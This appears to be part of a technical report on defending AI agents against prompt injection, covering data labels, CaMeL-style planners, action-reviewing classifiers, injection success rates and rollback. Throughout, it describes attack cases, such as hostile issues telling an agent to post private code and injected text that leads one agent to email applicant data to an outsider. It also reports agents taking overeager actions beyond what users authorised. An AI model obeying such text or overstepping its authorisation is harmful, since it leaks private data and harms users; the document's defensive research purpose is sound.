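| Several sources discuss the same topic, with no forbidden flow | 14 | 9 false alarms | 14 false alarms |

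Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the kind of flow that FIDES missed in the second row. NeuroTaint did much better in the first two groups, but the same researchers designed both the tool and the tests. Its errors in the third group suggest that it can report influence where the content is only similar.

### Labels on files and shell commands

A label in the harness does not automatically stay attached to data written to a file. If an agent writes private text to disk with a shell command and reads it back later, the harness may receive the text as ordinary command output, without the label.

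FIDES deals with this by having each tool specify which stored data it can read and change. For a shell tool, that data could include any file the sandbox lets it access, so a single private file could cause the output of every command to be labelled private. A sandbox that exposes fewer files therefore makes labels more useful as well as limiting damage.

The triage agent's microVM starts with only the public repository and standard packages, so the harness can give the whole microVM one label, initially untrusted and public. If the agent sends in a command or file after reading private code, the harness changes the label from public to private. Everything that leaves the microVM carries its label.

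*ActPlane* (2026) describes a more precise method that labels individual processes, files and network connections in the operating system. A process that reads a labelled file takes on the file's label and passes it to any program it starts and any file it writes. ActPlane never removes a label, so labels can still spread widely during a long session.

Data that outlasts a run needs to keep its label too. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes a separate cache for each integrity level, so that a more trusted run doesn't accidentally load text that a less trusted one saved.

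### Mistakes in assigning labels

The guarantees hold only if the labels are correct, so the code that assigns them is part of the trusted computing base. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) proposed labels for a search tool in GitHub's MCP server that can return issues from several repositories. The first version labelled the whole result public if any of the repositories was public, when it should have labelled it private if any was private. A search that matched one public and one private issue would have let an agent post the private one.

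The tests for this code checked for the wrong answer, so they passed. An automated review by GitHub's Copilot raised three other problems. A human reviewer then pointed out that a reader must have permission to see every private repository in the result. The author corrected the rule and its tests before merging the change on 13 May 2026.

A missing label can be as harmful as a wrong one. In that change, the server leaves the label off if it can't find out whether a repository is private. The software that receives the result should then assume the repository is private.

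Even carefully chosen labels are approximate. GitHub's server treats files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but a collaborator may have pasted in text from a stranger's email. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely.

Finding out who may read a repository also takes time. An early version of the file tool's label named only the repository's owner because fetching all the collaborators needed extra requests. GitHub described this as a known limitation. For a search with results from 30 private repositories, gokhanarkan's design would have needed 60 requests. Version 1.0.5 labels the data only as "private", and the agent's software looks up the readers when the agent tries to send the data somewhere, so the check uses the current list of readers.

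### Releasing private data on purpose

Sometimes the company wants to reveal something that depends on private data. For example, the agent can help the customer with the misread invoice date only after reading private code. Declassification is the deliberate release of data to readers its label would exclude.

An attacker must not be able to trigger a release. Suppose the triage agent had a tool that marked text as public. An attacker could file an issue with instructions for the model to read a private file, mark its contents as public and post them in a comment. The release policy would then allow the comment.

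Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that untrusted data have no influence on the decision to release. In FIDES, applying the action policy without the release policy has this effect, because private data can go to new readers only if everything the model has read is trusted. Microsoft gives an example for posting messages in Teams, its workplace chat service:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
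2. Otherwise, if every member of the channel may read the content, allow it.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, and list the users who would gain access.

The first rule protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues say that releases from a trusted context can be assumed intentional, but an agent that misunderstands its user could still post private data to the wrong channel. A company that worries about this can drop the first rule, though this will lead to more approval requests.

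The triage agent's context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads the first issue, so the first rule would never let it release anything. As with the history rule, a maintainer would have to approve any public comment the agent writes after reading private data. The approval request should show the exact text, with a notice that it would become public.

*SafeFlow* (2026) describes automatic releases of labelled data in multi-agent systems. Its policy engine releases data only if an explicit rule confirms that the task needs it and that the recipient may have it. A model can point to evidence, but its explanation can't remove a label, because an attacker who controlled the model could have it write a convincing reason for the release. Someone still has to define what each task needs, which is difficult for open-ended work such as answering bug reports.

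A company can also let an agent release a small amount of information without approval. FIDES can record in a label whether a value is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a fixed list or free text, and a policy can be more lenient with the first two. The triage agent could then send one of the 16 standard replies even after reading private code. The company would still need to limit how many replies the agent can send, since an attacker could extract a key from a long series.

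Raising data's integrity, called endorsement, needs similar protection. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a maintainer can approve a stranger's issue for the agent by adding a chosen tag or a thumbs-up, and another maintainer's thumbs-down overrides the approval. The agent must not be able to add these marks. Even then, a maintainer could approve an issue without noticing an instruction hidden in it, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can approve hostile text.

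None of these methods lets the triage agent automatically post "Version 4.2 fixes this" in its own words after it has read private code. The reply is harmless, but the harness can't confirm that the private code didn't influence it. To send the reply without review, the harness would have to generate it in a separate context that never contained the private code.

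## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Labels restrict the triage agent so much because a single context holds everything it has read. If the model that chooses the tool calls never reads a stranger's text, its context stays trusted and the harness can let it act. A second model with no tools that could do harm reads the text instead.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the untrusted text in variables and passes only their names to the privileged model.

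Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't delete anything. The privileged model doesn't see the summary either, because the summary could repeat the instruction. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

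Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes assistants less pleasant to use. A single mistake in the controller could also let untrusted text through. The design treats whatever the user enters as trusted, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which the user pasted in the attacker's text.

The design also leaves data values open to attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the controller then sends the document to that address.

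### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this attack in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to stop it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the privileged model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at each tool call.

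For Bob's document, the program could look like this:

```
notes   = read_notes("latest meeting")
name    = extract(notes, "Which document did Bob want?", Text)
address = extract(notes, "What is Bob's address?", Email)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before the program opens the notes. Each `extract` call sends the notes to the quarantined model, which must answer in the requested format.

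| Value or action | Sources | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes | Allows the read |
| `name` and `address` | The meeting notes | Records the source of each answer |
| `file` | The meeting notes and the document | Allows the read and records who may see the document |
| `send_email` | All of the above | Checks the address and the document's permitted readers |

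If the policy permits emails only to addresses the user already trusts, an attacker's address fails the last check. The system can then refuse to send the email or ask the user. Hostile notes can also name the wrong document. The policy blocks the email if Bob isn't allowed to read that document, but otherwise he receives the wrong file.

CaMeL differs from an ordinary agent in when it decides what to do. Let $q$ be the user's request and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the tool results so far. An ordinary agent chooses its next call as

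$$a_{k+1} = F(q, r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

so any result can change the choice in any way. CaMeL first computes a program $\pi = P(q)$ from the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and then runs

$$a_{k+1} = \pi(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

The results can determine which branch of $\pi$ runs, but they can't add a call that $\pi$ doesn't contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

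The privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Extraction is easier than planning, however, so the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper. It can even run on the user's own machine, so that the provider of the larger model never receives the private data.

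### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, the label-tracking system described earlier, plans one call at a time, so it can respond to the result of each call. It hides data returned by a tool only if the data would give the context a more restrictive label. It stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner may see an email's date but not its subject or body.

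The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it. For example, a policy can allow untrusted text in a message but require that the recipient be chosen in a trusted context. The planner can also ask a quarantined model about the value, and the answer is stored in a new variable. If neither is enough, the planner can inspect the value, but the planner's context then takes on the value's label.

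Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The agent makes five calls:

1. It reads the emails, which stay hidden.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and permits only yes or no.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the meeting's details, which stay hidden.
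5. It passes the details to the calendar tool.

The planner's context technically becomes untrusted at step 3, but a policy with looser rules for yes-or-no answers can still permit the calendar event. A single yes or no can't carry an instruction, although a hostile email can still put a false meeting on the calendar.

The version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework hides untrusted results by default. This saves tokens in the main model when the hidden text is long, but each question about the text requires a call to a second model, which receives the text only once and can't send follow-up questions. Developers can turn hiding off and rely on the label checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug.

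### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests how well agents do ordinary tasks and resist prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, with hostile instructions planted in the data that tools return. In 2025, Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic agent, both running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column shows how many tasks require the agent to see data before choosing its next step.

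| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks | Tasks where data decides the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded because its planner could inspect hostile text and then act on it. With checks, no attack succeeded against either agent, so the checks provided the security. They also reduced the basic agent's average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50% with checks because its hidden variables let it complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked.

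FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 points.

Tests have confirmed that CaMeL protects agents well but makes them less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injected text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, since rewording a text doesn't change its source. But on four of the five models, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence.

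Policy checks can cause much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

Giving the planner information about the policies can reduce the loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a planner that accounts for the policies when choosing its steps. On AgentDojo and a benchmark for web agents, it completed more tasks with less human help than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving the planner that information.

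Stronger models also lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to share. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because a tool result showed that the agent needed a step its program didn't contain.

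### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. A user asked for a Slack message summarizing the applicants, and the database contained a hostile instruction.

The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the hostile instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

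The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In multi-CaMeL, the interpreter blocks a request to another agent if the instructions in the request depend on a tool's output. That output must instead be passed in variables, which keep their labels and which the receiving planner can't read.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, divided among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

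| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much CaMeL would help them. GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't mean it is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers in larger tests have broken every frontier model tried.

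The same mistake could affect the two-agent version of the triage agent. If the agent that answers outsiders describes an issue in its request to the agent that reads private code, the stranger's text becomes the second agent's instructions.

### Agents that use a screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a screenshot can mix the user's own program with a stranger's text, and the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

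In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete program without seeing the screen. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model finds buttons and answers questions such as whether the login page is open. The programs have to anticipate many situations, so they averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

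A misleading screen can still change what the program does. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one and land on a hostile site. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this because the click was already part of the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and checking it with a second vision model, but found that an attacker can get past either check.

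*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that lets the planner see part of the screen. SA-CUA hides everything by default, then reveals the parts that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and fixed labels. If no rule reveals a safe part of the screen, the planner misses some information but isn't exposed to an attacker. On a version of RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that places hostile content in web pages and desktop programs, no attack on SA-CUA succeeded, and it completed 86.2% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B, while CaMeL adapted for computer use completed 18.5%.

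### Checking model-written code before it runs

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language's compiler to limit what an agent's code can do. A developer writes a program in Scala with gaps for the model to fill. For example, the call `agent[Int]("count the open issues")` has the model write code that produces a whole number. When the program reaches the call, the compiler checks the model's code. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again.

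If the compiler finds an error in the model's code, none of that code runs. For example, the model might write code that subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. An ordinary Python program could change the balance before it reached the error, but LACUNA would leave the balance unchanged.

Scala can also track capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. Code that opens a connection won't compile where the developer hasn't made a network capability available. LACUNA limits what a misled model's code can reach but, unlike CaMeL, doesn't prevent the model from reading hostile text.

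These checks don't have to make an agent much less capable. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, LACUNA solved 76% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. These figures don't measure resistance to attack.

### Values that have the right type but are wrong

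A type restricts the form of a value but doesn't ensure that the value is correct. An attacker's email address is a valid email address, and $499 is a valid refund amount even on a $20 order. Even one bit can do harm if it determines whether an agent makes a payment.

SA-CUA lets the planner use an untrusted value if it matches something a trusted source supplied. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. A component that has not seen the post works out which names to expect, using the planner's own knowledge or a trusted site. Ordinary code then compares the name in the post with the expected names. No model reads the suggestion when deciding whether to accept it, so text in the post can't persuade a model to accept it.

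The triage agent could use the same method for version numbers. If a stranger's issue mentions version 4.2, the harness can check that number against the company's list of releases. This would catch an invented version but not a real version unrelated to the bug. The check is strongest when the trusted source gives exactly one acceptable value.

Some tasks have no trusted value to compare with. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that text can sway an agent's judgement without being phrased as a command. An agent that reviews a paper or ranks products has to read the paper or the product descriptions, and whoever wrote them can include passages meant to raise the score. Ideally, the decision $J(q, d)$ on request $q$ and data $d$ would change only when the relevant content of $d$ changes, but no label can separate relevant content from persuasion.

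### Leaks through what the agent does

The steps an agent takes can also leak hidden data, as in the earlier example of the two stock replies. Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this kind in CaMeL. First, its interpreter can fail to track a secret that determines whether the program skips a step. Second, when a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and the code that manages retries is outside the part that tracks data. Each attempt can reveal one bit (whether the policy blocked it), and enough attempts could reveal a whole secret.

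An operator can limit the second leak by restricting retries. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the first leak. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value and conversation carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can affect public results only through whether a program finishes. A developer can make exceptions, but each one is visible in the code. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

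Branches cause a similar problem for integrity. If a program sends one fixed message when an untrusted answer is yes and another when it is no, both messages are trusted text, but an untrusted source determines which one is sent. Checking only the messages' labels would miss this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that track data but not branches aren't enough for every plan.

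### When a bug report has to decide the next step

Some tasks have the same steps whatever the data turns out to be. Write $S(d)$ for the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is $d$. Costa and colleagues call the task data-independent if one sequence works for all possible data:

$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

A model can plan how to send Bob his document without reading untrusted text, because the program it writes can pass his address along without showing it to the model. But a model planning a bug fix with no information from the bug report can only guess where to look, because a crash and a wrong invoice date require work on different files.

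Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on such tasks. Ma and colleagues found that 87.5% of fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of more precisely specified tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that planning in advance suits long, exploratory tasks poorly, because each result can change what the agent should do next. It proposes letting the side that reads untrusted text send the planner compressed updates during the task.

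*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes a way to pass on part of a bug report safely. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code, but it can return only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. The table shows what it could return for the customer's invoice problem.

| Field | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
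| Kind of bug | A fixed list | Date handling |
| Size of the fix | Small, several places or complex | Small |
| File | A number in the repository's file list | 112 |
| Lines | Two whole numbers | 40 and 58 |
| Role of these lines | A fixed list | Supporting context |

It can list only a limited number of code regions, because a long enough list of numbers could encode an instruction. A planner that has not seen the report then writes three possible plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, picks one and returns only its number. A third agent uses the chosen plan to write the fix on a clean copy of the code.

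The design was tested on 180 real bug reports with an added instruction to create an unrelated file. The defence reduced this attack's success rate to zero. It doesn't cover false bug reports, which can direct the planner to the wrong code or describe a necessary security check as a bug, so a maintainer still has to review the fix.

The triage agent could use this design with the microVM the company already has:

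1. A quarantined agent reads the issue inside the microVM, which contains no private code. It returns the fields in the table and a draft reply, which the harness keeps hidden from the planner.
2. The harness posts the draft on the issue that started the run. The draft's label is untrusted but public, so the release policy allows it.
3. The planner receives the fields and searches the code, including private repositories if necessary. It writes a fix or a report for staff.

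The harmless reply "Version 4.2 fixes this" can now go out without review, because the model that wrote it had no access to private code. The order also matters, because if the planner read private files before deciding whether to post the draft, its decision might reveal something about them.

In the invoice example, the planner uses the fields to find the public client, and from there traces the fault to the private server program. Its explanation is labeled private, so a maintainer must approve it before the customer can see it. The customer gets a quick general reply first and the specific workaround later.

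Hostile text can no longer make the planner leak private code in a comment, but a stranger can still influence the draft reply. The quarantined model might recommend a dangerous command or link to a malicious download, and the release policy would let the comment through because it contains nothing private.

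## Using classifiers, approvals and undo for harms that rules miss

A draft reply that recommends a dangerous command can pass every check the triage agent has so far. Labels record where text came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true or sensible. To limit such harms, the company can have a second model review the agent's actions, ask a person to approve a few of them, and make as many actions as possible reversible.

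### Harms that violate no label

An agent can do damage using only trusted data. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent had read only the request and the project's own data, the command would carry a trusted label, meaning that no outsider had influenced it. An action policy would then allow the command even if the agent had misunderstood the request.

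Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey addresses this behaviour.

Labels also allow a harmful request from someone entitled to make it. Suppose a maintainer tells the triage agent to open a pull request that removes a slow security check from the public library. The request is trusted and the code is public, so both policies permit the change, whether the maintainer is malicious or just in a hurry.

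Bad code can even gain a trusted label. A change based on a stranger's issue starts out untrusted but becomes part of the company's own code when a maintainer merges it. The merge is a legitimate endorsement, so it breaks no rule even if the maintainer overlooks a flaw. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that agents soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly. OpenAI trained an automated code reviewer as one layer of defence against this.

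Memory can spread a false claim from one run to many. Suppose a stranger writes in an issue that turning off certificate checks fixes a connection error, and the triage agent saves this advice. The note keeps its untrusted label, but the label blocks nothing because the agent already answers every stranger from an untrusted context. The agent may then repeat the advice to each customer who reports the error. Anthropic expects that classifiers will need to check what an agent loads at the start of a session.

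Text can also reach an agent's context from places that people don't think of as input. After the phishing exercise described earlier, Anthropic staff shared the prompt that had worked on their internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent read it.

An agent may rely too much on another agent's output because both are part of the same system. In the design with a quarantined agent, for example, the planner accepts any file and line numbers of the permitted type, even if they are wrong because of a false bug report.

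### A model that reviews actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model call that allows or blocks an action. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it, partly because users can review and reverse edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving a command, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates of both stages:

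| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions are ones where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 benign commands and 10 overeager ones. With both stages, the expected results are:

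$$1000 \times 0.004 = 4 \text{ benign commands blocked}$$

$$10 \times 0.83 = 8.3 \text{ overeager commands caught}, \qquad 10 \times 0.17 = 1.7 \text{ missed}$$

About two-thirds of the blocks are therefore justified. The first stage alone would miss only 0.7 overeager commands, but it would block 85 benign ones. If overeager commands were a hundred times rarer, with 10 for every 100,000 benign ones, about 400 blocks would be mistaken and 8.3 would be correct.

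The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If no user is available, as with the triage agent, Claude Code ends the run.

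Auto mode also checks work that one agent hands to another. It reviews the task before a sub-agent starts, because the sub-agent would treat the task as a request from its user. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did and can attach a warning to the result. This helps prevent agents from trusting each other when they shouldn't, but the agent that receives the result can still ignore the warning.

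### Automated review compared with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

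Testers rejected only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Reviewing every command together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so adding routine prompts to auto mode would have achieved little. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. The commands were also more obviously dangerous than many overeager actions, so the 89% doesn't replace the earlier 83%.

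Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that it reviews only requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. They give a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

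- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different cases. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers no guarantee and shouldn't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

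Neither product's action reviewer examines ordinary edits inside the project, so the company needs a separate code review to catch bad changes. A reviewer that doesn't receive tool results also can't tell whether a comment about the billing service's retries came from private code, so the release policy has to keep private details from leaking that way. A classifier would be more useful for checking the triage agent's draft replies for destructive commands, suspicious links and advice to turn off security features.

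### How often injection still succeeds

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, but determined attackers still succeed. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 given earlier were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} = 1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

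The table makes the same comparison for other Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differed, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
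|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the rate in every row, probably in part because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the overall rate is only 4.3%, because attacks never succeed in the other 19 scenarios.

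Other factors make the formula only a rough guide. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the chance of success on later attempts. A reported rate of 0.1% may also be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, so the predicted chance of at least one success in 100 attempts ranges from about 5% to 14%.

Opus 5, from July 2026, had the lowest attack success rate in its comparison. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

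The attack success rate also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Opus 5 did much better in browsers, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

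Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Other attacks might still succeed, because these had been optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt to the models in the test. The test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added, because even without auto mode or other added safeguards, the newer Claude models let through only 0.09% of the attacks on average.

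The triage agent's company can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. For example, it could run the agent on only a few issues a day from each new account and pause an account after a suspected attack. An attacker could open more accounts, but a limit on total automatic runs would still slow the attack. Legitimate customers might then have to wait during busy periods.

### Keeping human approval for a few decisions

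In Anthropic's usage data from 2026, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The difference suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is unsafe.

Microsoft proposes asking a person for approval only when it matters, as in the Teams policy described earlier. That policy uses account numbers to list the people who would gain access. Few approvers would recognise those numbers, so a real product should show the people's names.

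For the invoice bug, a maintainer could receive this request:

| Question | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| What will happen? | The agent will post a comment on a public issue |
| Who would newly see the information? | Anyone on the internet; only staff can see it now |
| What would they see? | The exact text of the comment |
| What private data might it reveal? | The agent read the server program that handles invoice dates |
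| Who started the run? | A customer outside the company |

The harness should fill in these fields from its labels and logs. If the model wrote the explanation, injected text could make a leak look routine.

This approach reduces the number of requests and makes each one clearer. If 50 of every 1,000 issues lead the agent to read private code, maintainers review 50 replies instead of 1,000. The agent should also need their approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a shared branch. Microsoft suggests flagging destructive tools for review based on the descriptions that MCP servers publish about their tools.

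Some actions should be blocked even if the user approves them, because the user may have been deceived, like the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier is meant to refuse even if the user asks for them. But the classifier has to recognise the action first, so this is weaker than keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

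### Undoing mistakes

A company can accept more mistakes if it can reverse them quickly, for example by restoring an earlier snapshot of the sandbox (a rollback). Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a system that saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so that saving or restoring takes less than 10 milliseconds. Saving a snapshot before each of 100 commands would take less than a second in total.

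Another design in Rashidi's survey groups an agent's actions into transactions, which either finish completely or leave no change. In its designers' tests, the design intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback succeeded. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues proposed after studying reports of file misuse, stages an agent's changes so the user can inspect them before they take effect. It also takes snapshots for correcting mistakes later.

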